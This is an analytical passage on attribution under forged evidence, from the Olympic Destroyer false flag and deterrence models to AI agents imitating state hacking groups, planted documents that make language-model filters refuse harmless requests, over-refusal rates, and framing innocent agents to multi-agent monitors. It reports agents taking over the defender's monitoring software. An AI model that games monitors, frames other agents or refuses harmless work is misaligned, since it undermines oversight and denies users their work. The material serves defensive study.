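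Delay gives investigators time to work and lets public anger subside, which should reduce R. But India still struck after waiting 12 days in 2019 and 15 days in 2025. Waiting also gives militants time to leave their camps and the other army time to prepare. India's slow mobilization in 2001 gave Pakistan that time, and the Indian army then began planning for much faster attacks. Such plans make the threat more frightening but leave less time to discover a mistake.

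The remaining remedy is to avoid publishing an automatic trigger. A threat of war deters a government that would suffer in the war, but it attracts a militant group that wants one. Suppose a government that sponsors an attack gains 5 if India doesn't respond and loses 20 if India goes to war. An attack benefits the government only if the probability of war is below 20%. An independent group that loses 3 by attacking and gains 10 if war follows benefits only if the probability is above 30%. If India publishes an automatic trigger and follows through 90% of the time, the threat deters the government but gives the group an average gain of 6 per attack. If India never responds, the government has a reason to attack but the group doesn't.

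A probability between 20% and 30% deters both the sponsoring government and the group. India could come close to this by judging each attack separately and keeping its criteria secret, though it could not set the odds precisely, and militants could still estimate them from its past responses. There may also be no probability that deters both. If the sponsoring government would lose only 10 in a war, the probability has to exceed 33% to deter it, and at that level the group gains from attacking. India would then have to decide which kind of attacker it faces more often, and India and Pakistan disagree about that.

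## The 2018 Winter Olympics cyberattack: evidence planted to blame another state

The cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was a false flag, meaning that the hackers planted evidence to make investigators blame someone else. They copied an identifying mark from North Korean malware into their own. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. The militants in Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, can start a war even if everyone knows who they are.

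### What the malware did

On 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony, a program that researchers called Olympic Destroyer spread through computers supporting the Games. According to Talos, Cisco's security research group, the Olympic website went offline, so visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost wireless access. One part of the program, a wiper, deleted backups and overwrote files in shared folders. The attack disrupted thousands of computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020). It also hit two hotels, a supplier of ski resort software and the French IT company Atos, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

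Security companies soon blamed Russia, North Korea, Iran or China, based mostly on a few samples of the malware. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* noted that other experts widely criticized these early claims for lacking evidence. A wrong attribution could have done harm, because world leaders were hoping to rebuild relations with North Korea at the time.

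### Clues to several suspects

Talos collected the clues that analysts had found in the code. Several pointed to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for North Korea. Others pointed to two Chinese groups, APT3 and APT10, or to the hackers behind NotPetya, malware that had caused enormous damage in June 2017.

| Clue | Suspect | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A file name similar to those in an attack on a Bangladeshi bank | Lazarus | The earlier names were public |
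| A wiper that overwrites only the start of large files | Lazarus | Published reports described the method |
| 18.5% of the code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | Both borrow from a free program |
| A function that generates encryption keys | APT10 | None known, as only APT10 had used it before |
| Similar ways of spreading, and unused fragments of attack code | NotPetya's authors | The fragments were public and may be a trap or an abandoned feature |

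The most persuasive clue was a "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a program, listing the tools used to build it and how many components each one produced. According to Security Affairs, the Moscow security company Kaspersky found that the wiper's header was a "100% match" with Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

That would have been close to proof if nobody could copy a header. Suppose all Lazarus malware carried this header and 1% of other attackers would copy it. The likelihood ratio would be 100, and a defender who was 10% sure beforehand that Lazarus was guilty should become 92% sure. If 10% would copy it, the ratio would be 10, and the defender should become only 53% sure. Checking the header against more files would not help, because it would not show how many attackers are willing to forge it.

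### How researchers exposed the forgery

Kaspersky's researchers compared the header with the wiper it was supposed to describe and published their findings on the company's research blog, Securelist. The header listed components from Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The header perfectly described a Lazarus file but did not match the wiper, so somebody must have copied it.

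The researchers also found another version of the wiper with a genuine header. Its timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it less than two hours after striking the hotels, and it lacked the earlier 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. Securelist's explanation is that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. A timestamp can be false, so this is weaker evidence than the mismatch between the header and the code.

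The forgery doesn't completely clear North Korea. Lazarus could have put a clumsy copy of its own fingerprint in the wiper so that investigators would think someone had framed it. This would have been a strange plan, since it depended on researchers finding an obscure header and then noticing that it was false. According to SBS, Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters he was certain the attackers had planted the fingerprint, but he did not know who they were.

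Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still left the question of responsibility open. It mentioned that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. Anyone can rent such services, so this clue was also weak. Some readers may distrust a Russian company's finding that cleared North Korea without accusing Russia, but anyone with the two files can check that the header is false.

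In 2016, more than a year before the Games, specialists publicly explained how to use Rich headers to identify malware. Securelist suggests that the attackers gambled on a researcher finding the header and using it. Publishing the method therefore helped someone forge the evidence it relies on. Dark Reading reported that Kamluk's team kept some of its other clues about the attackers secret. This made those clues harder to forge, but it also meant that outsiders could not check them.

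### Why governments blamed Russian military intelligence

Later in February 2018, two unnamed American intelligence officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The attackers had also used North Korean internet addresses. The American government made its case publicly in October 2020 by charging six GRU officers from Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the same unit with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

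The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that the conspirators deliberately imitated Lazarus malware. It also alleges that, in preparation for the attack, Anatoliy Kovalev wrote an email on 28 November 2017 that appeared to come from an Olympic official, and that the group sent a version of it to 29 addresses at the Games' organizing committee the same day. Prosecutors could hardly have learned from the malware alone who drafted an email, so they probably had records from accounts or computers the officers used. The Justice Department thanked Google, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments for their help.

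On 5 December 2017, the International Olympic Committee barred Russian athletes from competing under their flag because of state-sponsored doping. The indictment describes the hacking campaign as retaliation for the ban, but it also dates the first preparations to early November, a month earlier, so the ban can't explain how the campaign began. Russia already had a grievance by November, since sports federations had excluded 111 of its athletes from the 2016 Summer Olympics.

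Russia denies involvement, and the Justice Department notes that the charges are only accusations. The case against the GRU is still much stronger than any case based on the code, because it combines a motive, named individuals and the judgment of two governments. But the public can't examine most of the evidence. Talos predicted this problem in 2018, writing that organizations with intelligence sources may be the least likely to share what they know.

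### A defender with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how such uncertainty affects deterrence. In this model the defender doesn't know who attacked, unlike in the model of provocation between two leaders, which Baliga also co-wrote.

In each period, at most one of several potential attackers has an opportunity to strike. An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender then sees a signal, which includes everything it knows about the origin of a possible attack. It gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when

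probability of guilt ≥ 1 − y.

This is an evidence threshold, so a defender who gains 0.25 from justified retaliation needs to be 75% sure who attacked before retaliating. An attacker strikes when its gain from attacking, x, is greater than the resulting increase in its chance of punishment. If the defender often punishes it for things it hasn't done, it has less to lose by attacking.

The model allows for three kinds of error, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each:

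- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test.
- **Detection failure.** For more than a year, Iran blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage for the damage that Stuxnet was doing to its centrifuges.
- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

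### How one suspect shelters another

Suppose there are two suspects. A attacks in a given period with probability 0.08 and B with probability 0.02, and they never attack together. After an attack, the signal points to the true attacker 80% of the time and to the other suspect 20% of the time. When it points to A, the probability that A is guilty is

(0.08 × 0.8) / (0.08 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2) = 0.064/0.068 = 0.94.

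When the signal points to B, the probability that B is guilty is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.016) = 0.5, because A attacks more often and its attacks produce as many false signals against B as B's own attacks produce true ones. A defender with a threshold of 0.75 therefore never punishes B. If A attacked as rarely as B, the probability would be 0.8, and the defender would punish B.

B can take advantage of this by attacking more often. It reaches the threshold of 0.75 only when its probability of attacking rises to 0.06, three times the original level. Its extra attacks also make A a less likely suspect. Baliga and colleagues proved that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and the total probability of an attack rises.

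This process has a limit because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks compared with the others. As B catches up with A, more of the suspicion falls on B. Baliga and colleagues therefore found a single equilibrium, however many attackers there are. They criticize the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China, because neglecting weaker adversaries encourages them to attack, which gives Russia and China more suspects to hide behind.

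### What forged evidence changes

Now suppose B learns to imitate A, so that 90% of B's attacks produce a signal against A. The probability that A is guilty after such a signal falls to

0.064 / (0.064 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.064/0.082 = 0.78.

| Signal against A | Probability that A is guilty | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B doesn't imitate A | 0.94 | Punishes A | Punishes A, wrongly in 6% of cases |
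| B imitates A in 90% of its attacks | 0.78 | Doesn't punish A | Punishes A, wrongly in 22% of cases |

Forgery can therefore help the suspect it is meant to incriminate. With a threshold of 0.85, the defender no longer acts on signals against A, even though A is still responsible for most of them. A could raise its probability of attacking from 0.08 to almost 0.13 before the defender would act on such a signal again. Baliga and colleagues discuss a similar problem with attacks from computers in China. Other states have a reason to route attacks through those computers, and the Chinese government can cite this possibility when it denies responsibility.

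These figures assume that the defender knows about the imitation. A defender that doesn't know will still calculate a 0.94 probability that A is guilty and punish A. It will expect to be wrong in 6% of cases but will be wrong in 22%. Learning about forgery makes a defender less likely to punish innocent suspects, but it also makes the defender hesitate to punish guilty ones.

It also changes how a defender should interpret evidence that points to B. B now rarely leaves such evidence, so most of it comes from A's attacks, and the probability that A is guilty is 0.016/0.018 = 0.89. Strictly speaking, a defender with a threshold of 0.85 should then punish A when the evidence points to B. This depends on knowing B's habits exactly, and few governments would want to defend such a decision in public.

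A better remedy is a source of evidence that B can't forge. Suppose an intelligence source independently identifies the true attacker 80% of the time. If both the malware and this source point to A, the probability that A is guilty is 0.0512/(0.0512 + 0.0036) = 0.93, so the defender can act again. But both point to A in only 64% of A's attacks, so A escapes 36% of the time, up from 20% before B began imitating it.

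Baliga and colleagues extended their model to ask whom an attacker would imitate. For simplicity, they let only one attacker imitate others. Other things being equal, it imitates a suspect more often if that suspect is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. A suspect with a recognizable style is useful to imitate because a signal pointing to it normally leaves little doubt. North Korea fits this description because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues also cite Russian hackers who used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

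The more often an imitator poses as one suspect, the less the defender trusts signals pointing to that suspect, so the imitator may do better by alternating between several. Olympic Destroyer mixed clues to several groups within a single attack. Recorded Future thought this might be an attempt to dilute the evidence and confuse researchers. Some of the overlaps with those groups may also have come from ordinary borrowing of public code.

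### When better information backfires

Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can encourage attacks if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In their hypothetical example, Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates against a country only if the probability that it was the attacker reaches 0.75. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then Israeli with probability 0.76, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

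Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss now look Saudi. This has three effects:

1. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi with probability only 0.38, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, the probability that such an attack really is Israeli falls to 0.62.
3. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

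Iran would have been better off not detecting those attacks. Better detection is safe if it doesn't make identification worse, and reducing false alarms always helps in the model.

More certainty about the culprit can also backfire, even with a single suspect. Suppose an alarm sounds in three quarters of periods when North Korea attacks and in a quarter of periods when it doesn't. North Korea gains a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time and the defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms.

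American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of all attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained it. The United States retaliates after only a third of those alarms, and North Korea raises its attack rate from a quarter to a third.

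Both results depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. If the defender improves its methods secretly, attackers don't adapt and the extra information can only help. This supports keeping some attribution methods secret, as Kamluk did, although Baliga and colleagues doubt that attackers would stay completely unaware of an improvement.

### Committing to retaliate after the right signals

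The defender in these examples decides whether to retaliate after seeing the signal, when it is too late to prevent the attack. If it could commit to a policy beforehand, it would also consider how that policy affects future attackers. Baliga and colleagues proved that the best commitment doesn't increase any attacker's probability of striking and may reduce it, though it doesn't require more retaliation after every signal.

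In their example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. Its gain from doing so is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. The defender sees either nothing unusual, a weak warning, or a strong warning.

| What the defender sees | Probability without an attack | Probability after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Weak warning | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strong warning | 1/6 | 1/2 |

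Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either warning. Attacking raises the chance of a strong warning by a third, so it raises the chance of punishment by only a sixth. Because this is less than 0.25, the attacker strikes at every opportunity.

The best commitment is to ignore weak warnings and retaliate after three quarters of strong ones. Attacking then raises the chance of punishment by 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.25, just enough to deter the attacker when its gain is low. The overall probability of an attack falls from a half to a quarter. Ignoring weak warnings doesn't weaken deterrence, because they are equally likely whether or not the attacker strikes. Once attacks are rarer, three out of four weak warnings are false.

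The policy is hard to carry out. Half of all strong warnings are now false too, so when the defender's threshold is 0.8, as it sometimes is in this example, it must retaliate half the time despite being only 50% sure. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce the policy by giving military commanders a doctrine and penalizing those who violate it.

Their result is an argument against trying to deter cyberattacks by holding governments responsible for any attack launched from their territory. A computer's location is weak evidence of who launched an attack, and retaliating on that basis would mostly endanger innocent states. Baliga and colleagues recommend focusing on informative signals and on adversaries that a little more retaliation would deter, who may not be the most aggressive. But they analyse commitment and false flags separately. If a government published a promise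 to respond to one kind of evidence, a third party would also know what to forge.

Deterrence also depends on the type of retaliation. Maass advised defenders to prepare responses that are less harmful to themselves. Such a response can weaken deterrence if it also hurts the attacker less, because a defender unsure who attacked may use it instead of a stronger one. In the model, a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some objections, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

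### AI agents that imitate known hacking groups

Forging the Lazarus header took specialist knowledge. In *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether AI agents could imitate the general methods of known hacking groups without such knowledge. They took descriptions of five groups from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, and gave them to agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The five included Lazarus, which North Korea runs, and Sandworm, which the United States blames for framing Lazarus.

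Each agent spent about five and a half hours attacking a simulated network while another AI agent defended it. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of five groups, two networks and two defending models. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 computers in each of the ten runs on a company network. They failed or reached a stalemate in all ten runs on a military network, which had stronger barriers between its parts.

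In the ten successful runs, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The match was closest for APT29, a Russian group (33 of 41 techniques), and weakest for Lazarus (21 of 38). For Sandworm, it was 60%. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals could now plausibly pass for state hackers, and that attribution based on methods is collapsing.

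The evidence doesn't show that human analysts would blame the wrong group, because nobody showed them the results. The match rate also doesn't measure how distinctive the techniques are. Scanning a network and guessing passwords appear in all five profiles, so an agent can score well with techniques that don't distinguish one group from another. To deceive an analyst, it would have to resemble the group it was imitating more than it resembled the other suspects.

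The agents also left out much of what real groups do. None of them broke in with deceptive emails, wrote custom malware, encrypted its communications with the computers it controlled, or tried to hinder forensic investigators. Olympic Destroyer, by contrast, was custom malware, and the campaign behind it included many deceptive emails. In eight of the ten successful runs, the agents took over the defender's monitoring software, a technique that was not in any group's profile. An analyst might have recognized this as a habit of the AI agents.

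Most of the leading authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company that developed the agents' software and one of the defending models. Another author comes from the company that supplied the simulated networks. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that AI agents are powerful. A language model first drafted each list of techniques, although a person checked it against the records.

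The study is better evidence that attackers' methods might become harder to tell apart if many real attackers used similar agents, even if none of them tried to frame anyone. All five kinds of agent began with the same techniques in every run, and differences appeared only in the successful attacks, after the agents had got further into the network. In the example with two suspects, this similarity would reduce the signal's accuracy from 80% towards 50%. At 50%, the signal would be no better than a coin toss, and A would be guilty with probability 0.8 after every attack, whatever the evidence, because it attacks more often. A defender with a threshold of 0.85 would never punish anyone, and one with a threshold of 0.75 would punish A for every attack, including all of B's.

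Balassone and colleagues cite a report by Google's threat intelligence group that real attackers have begun deploying malware that uses language models to write or disguise code during an attack. This could remove some of the coding habits that analysts look for. But Google also linked some of this malware to APT28, another GRU group, so using AI hasn't always prevented attribution. Automating attribution with language models is also risky for defenders, because Mezzi and colleagues, also cited in the study, found that these models attribute attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence.

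Investigators can also use evidence other than an attacker's methods, such as the records that the American prosecutors apparently used to work out who had written which email. An attacker who rents a commercial AI model may leave similar records with the company that runs it, but one who runs a model on their own computers would not.

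## AI safeguards set off against harmless users and agents

Human analysts had time to examine the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, but automatic safeguards usually respond before anyone has looked at the evidence. A third party therefore has to deceive only a program.

A third party can provoke false alarms from two kinds of safeguard for language models. One is a filter that scores each request to a model and blocks those it rates unsafe. The other is a monitor that scores each agent in a group of language-model agents and isolates or overrides any that seem malicious.

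### Allergy attacks on network filters

In the 2000s engineers built systems to stop new computer worms without waiting for a person to analyse them. These systems looked for suspicious traffic, extracted a pattern its messages shared, called a signature, and blocked all traffic that contained it. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how an outsider could make such a system produce signatures for harmless traffic and so block legitimate users.

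*Paper 4* (2007), a reader's summary of the article, explains that many of these systems used one method to detect attacks and another to create signatures. The feature that made traffic suspicious therefore didn't have to be the one the system later blocked.

In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, a system can't protect itself by testing each new signature against a record of that traffic and discarding any that match. They devised two attacks that this test can't stop. For example, a record from last month contains no requests for a web page that opens next month, so a signature that blocks the new page would pass the test.

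### Filters that block harmless requests

A language-model filter scores the whole text of a request, including anything the user's software adds to it. Llama Guard, for example, is a separate language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and its training sets the threshold between the two labels. Other models have no separate filter and are trained to refuse unsafe requests themselves. Either way, a user whose request is judged unsafe gets a refusal instead of an answer.

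Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who can add text to someone else's requests, for example by tampering with that person's software. They measured how often the safeguards rejected harmless questions about general knowledge, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The ranges in the table cover several versions of the attack.

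| Safeguard | What the attacker could do | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Inspect the model's parameters | 39–97% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Inspect the model's parameters | 65–98% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Inspect the model's parameters | 82–99% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Inspect the model's parameters | 89–100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only send queries | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only send queries | 16–53% |
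| GPT-4o | Only send queries | 12–16% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked more harmless requests than the original Llama Guard in every version of the attack. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers had paid too little attention to provoked false alarms. They suggested that GPT-4o resisted better because of its reasoning ability, but did not test this explanation.

Hiding the model's parameters gave limited protection. In three comparable versions of the attack, Llama Guard 3 blocked an average of 92% of harmless requests when the attacker could inspect them and 74% when the attacker could only send queries. An attacker limited to queries could still learn much of what it needed by trial and error, as the program Tester did in Axelrod's tournament.

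The researchers also tried two existing countermeasures: making random changes to each request before the filter reads it, and adding text meant to counteract the attack. At best, these reduced the share of harmless requests blocked during an attack to about 40%, and they made the filter much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the added text and one form of the random changes, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, it would miss at least 7 of them and block about 100 harmless ones. Unlike a randomized threshold, random changes to a request degrade the evidence the filter relies on.

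These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how often current filters would fail. They also apply only if the attacker has already reached the user's software. Zhang and colleagues advise users to protect that software and to inspect it by hand if many requests fail.

### Documents that make a model refuse

An attacker doesn't need access to the user's software if the model looks up documents before answering. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted documents in the collections that these models search. The documents set off the models' safety training, so the models refused to answer unrelated, legitimate questions.

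The researchers tested eight models on three sets of questions. With one planted document for each question, the models refused 65–97% of questions in the first set, 25–69% in the second and 25–65% in the third. GPT-4 refused 79%, 25% and 25%, respectively. The planted documents made up about 0.1% or less of each collection.

The attacker had to know the questions in advance, which is easier for common questions than for unusual ones. The researchers also excluded questions that the systems had failed to answer before the attack, which removed 43% of the first set. They counted replies such as "Sorry, I don't know" as refusals, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to safety training. They found some existing defences insufficient.

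Here the person asking the question is innocent, and the suspicious text comes from someone else. A safeguard that gives the question and the documents one combined score doesn't identify which of them is suspicious. It could discard a suspicious document and answer from the rest only if it had a way to assess each document separately.

Stricter safeguards can also block many harmless requests without any third party provoking them. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that one defence reduced the success rate of attacks on a Llama 3 model to 5.46%, but made the model refuse 75.96% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts that models refuse tend to resemble harmful ones in the models' internal representations. A nurse's question about lethal doses is therefore probably closer to the refusal threshold than a request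 for a recipe, so it would take less to get it blocked.

An outsider can also disable a safeguard without provoking a false alarm. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that make an agent's filter spend too long on its analysis. The operator must then keep the agent waiting or let it continue unchecked.

### Monitors that isolate suspect agents

A false alarm in a group of agents can remove a member whose skills the others need. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that blame is also hard to assign when several malicious agents may be active and coalitions shift. Unfamiliar data, poor design or compromised software from a supplier may also cause a failure without any malicious agent.

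*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that harm can result from many individually reasonable actions. Better records don't help then, because no single step caused the harm. Harmless agents can also look suspicious when they respond to a real fault. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that if several agents switch to their backup plans together, a monitor may be unable to tell whether a failure or an attacker caused the switch.

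*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that distinguishes attackers from "infected" agents, which are harmless agents that an attacker has misled. The monitor analyses what the agents write and whom they write to, then estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of the agent that it rates least likely to be an attacker, and a language model rewrites the replies of infected agents.

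One of its thresholds depends on how fast suspicion changes. INFA-Guard keeps a smoothed infection probability for each agent:

smoothed value = 0.3 × latest estimate + 0.7 × previous smoothed value.

If this value rises by 0.05 or more for an agent that still seems harmless, INFA-Guard flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour. For example, if the smoothed value was 0.10 and the latest estimate is 0.30, the new smoothed value is 0.16, a rise of 0.06. If the neighbours' highest probability of being an attacker is 0.20 and their highest probability of being infected is 0.12, INFA-Guard labels the neighbour with the 0.20 probability an attacker and replaces it.

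Zhou and colleagues call this principle "guilt by association". The rule can find an attacker early, but it compares the neighbours only with one another and sets no minimum level of suspicion. A third party that makes one agent seem increasingly infected could therefore get an innocent neighbour replaced.

In a test attack on agents based on GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced the share of agents behaving maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds from 67.5% with no defence to 2.1%. In another test, the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. INFA-Guard has a rule for clearing isolated agents that it has probably flagged by mistake, but Zhou and colleagues do not report its false-positive rate, the share of innocent agents it flags.

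| Monitor | What it scores | What happens to a flagged agent | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-Guard | Messages and who receives them | Replacement, or rewriting of its replies | Not reported |
| GroupGuard | Support and criticism between agents, then answers to test questions | Permanent loss of its outgoing connections | Not reported; accuracy 71–88% |
| DART | Unusual behaviour and reputation over time | Quarantine | 0% |

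*DART* (2026) reports that its monitor isolated all three malicious agents in a simulation and none of the 19 honest ones. With so few honest agents, this is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is very low. If the monitor had a 10% chance of flagging each honest agent independently, it would still flag none of the 19 in about one in seven simulations.

### Framing an innocent agent

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack close to framing. Two malicious agents in a group of five repeatedly criticized one innocent agent, whether or not it was right, to destroy its credibility with the others. This led the group to a wrong answer in 43–51% of cases on average, depending on the model.

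GroupGuard's monitor looks for an agent that receives unusually heavy criticism from a few others and quickly loses support. It treats this agent as the victim and its main critics as suspects, which makes it harder to frame an agent simply by criticizing it. But these signs don't depend on whether the criticism is correct. If two honest agents kept correcting a malicious one, they could become suspects.

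The monitor then gives suspects multiple-choice questions designed to tempt malicious agents into revealing themselves. Against this attack, its overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the model. If accuracy means the share of agents labelled correctly, a monitor that labelled all five agents innocent would score 60%.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to make the monitor isolate an innocent agent, so their results don't show how easily someone could frame one.

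*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who shift blame, for example by getting a harmless agent to give the user a false answer. After a task, a language-model auditor reads the record and identifies the agent responsible. Across all the attacks, it was right 98% of the time.

This figure applies only when an attack has occurred. The researchers tell the auditor to assume there was one, because they expect users to request an audit only when something seems wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 audits follow an ordinary mistake or delay. If the auditor always names someone, it blames an innocent agent in all 20 and in about 2 of the 80 real attacks, so about 22% of its accusations are false. A third party could exploit this by causing a delay that prompts an audit.

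An accusation can do harm even if no monitor acts on it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how agents damage their own correct work when someone falsely accuses them of an error. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

### Milder responses

A defender can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding less severely. *SoK* (2026), an overview of multi-agent security, lists options including rewriting messages, rerouting communication, quarantining agents, and later revoking their authority or restoring shared data to an earlier state.

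Suppose a malicious agent does 10 units of harm if the defender ignores it. Rewriting its messages reduces this to 4, and removing it reduces the harm to zero. Rewriting an innocent agent's messages costs 1, while removing an innocent agent costs 9. If p is the probability that the agent is malicious, the average losses are:

- **Ignoring it:** 10p
- **Rewriting its messages:** 4p + (1 − p)
- **Removing it:** 9(1 − p)

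If removal is the only possible response, the defender should remove an agent once the probability p that it is malicious exceeds 0.47. If the defender can also rewrite messages, it should do so when p is between 0.14 and 0.67, and remove the agent only above 0.67. Someone who frames an innocent agent and raises p to 0.5 then causes a loss of 1 instead of 9, because the defender rewrites messages instead of removing the agent. If p starts at 0.2, the planted clue needs a likelihood ratio of 8 to get the agent removed, up from 3.6 when removal is the only response.

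Rewriting, the milder response, starts at a lower level of suspicion, so the defender intervenes against more innocent agents. It also leaves another opening for salami tactics, because a malicious agent can keep suspicion at 0.6 and do 4 units of harm in every round. The defender therefore needs to keep count of earlier interventions.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, proposed a mild response to a flagged agent, reminding it of its role and task over several messages, and a severe one, removing it from the group. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in five tests with each of two models. Reminders led to a higher success rate than removal in seven of the ten comparisons, a lower rate in two and the same rate in one. The average was 62% with reminders, 60% with removal and 56.5% with no defence. The milder response was therefore no less effective overall, but neither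 helped much.

An even narrower response is to correct individual sentences. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes a monitor that corrects false statements and keeps the rest of the agent's reply. To score how suspicious an agent is, the monitor adds up its confidence in each error it finds. Unlike the cumulative detectors in factories, it makes no allowance for ordinary mistakes. If the monitor is equally confident about each error, an agent that makes two errors in 30 sentences scores twice as high as an agent that makes one error in five.

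A defender can also give suspect agents less influence. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a central system assigns trust scores and sends each agent the weights to give the others. Agents can't see their own scores, which makes the scores harder to manipulate. But this also hides a wrongly lowered score from an innocent agent, which then has no reason to contest it.

### Signatures, second checks and false reports

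Digital signatures make some forms of framing much harder. In the system Laws and colleagues designed, each agent signs its messages and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone with the full record can detect a changed or missing message. An attacker can't forge a message from another agent without breaking the cryptography, whereas the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer had no such protection.

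A signature shows who sent a message but not why. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that signing doesn't protect against a compromised agent. If an attacker misleads an innocent agent into sending a harmful message, the valid signature identifies that agent rather than the attacker.

The response to an alarm has to account for the chance that the flagged user or agent is harmless. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that blocks a flagged agent's next action and terminates the agent. The design assumes that attackers can't alter the records, so it doesn't cover attackers who forge records to frame an agent. Even with accurate records, the system could terminate an agent that someone else had misled.

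*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a way to show that someone has shifted blame onto an innocent party. Investigators compare each party's conduct with a declared standard and replay the events with specific deviations corrected. If the blamed party no longer looks responsible once another party's conduct is corrected, this is evidence of framing. The method requires a standard for correct behaviour and the ability to repeat the events exactly, which may be difficult when agents from several companies are involved.

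A second check can prevent many kinds of false alarm. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that adding a check before a disruptive response can't increase false alarms under normal conditions. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of innocent agents and 90% of malicious ones. If an independent second check confirms 20% of the flags on innocent agents and 90% of those on malicious ones, the defender acts against 1% of innocent agents and 81% of malicious ones.

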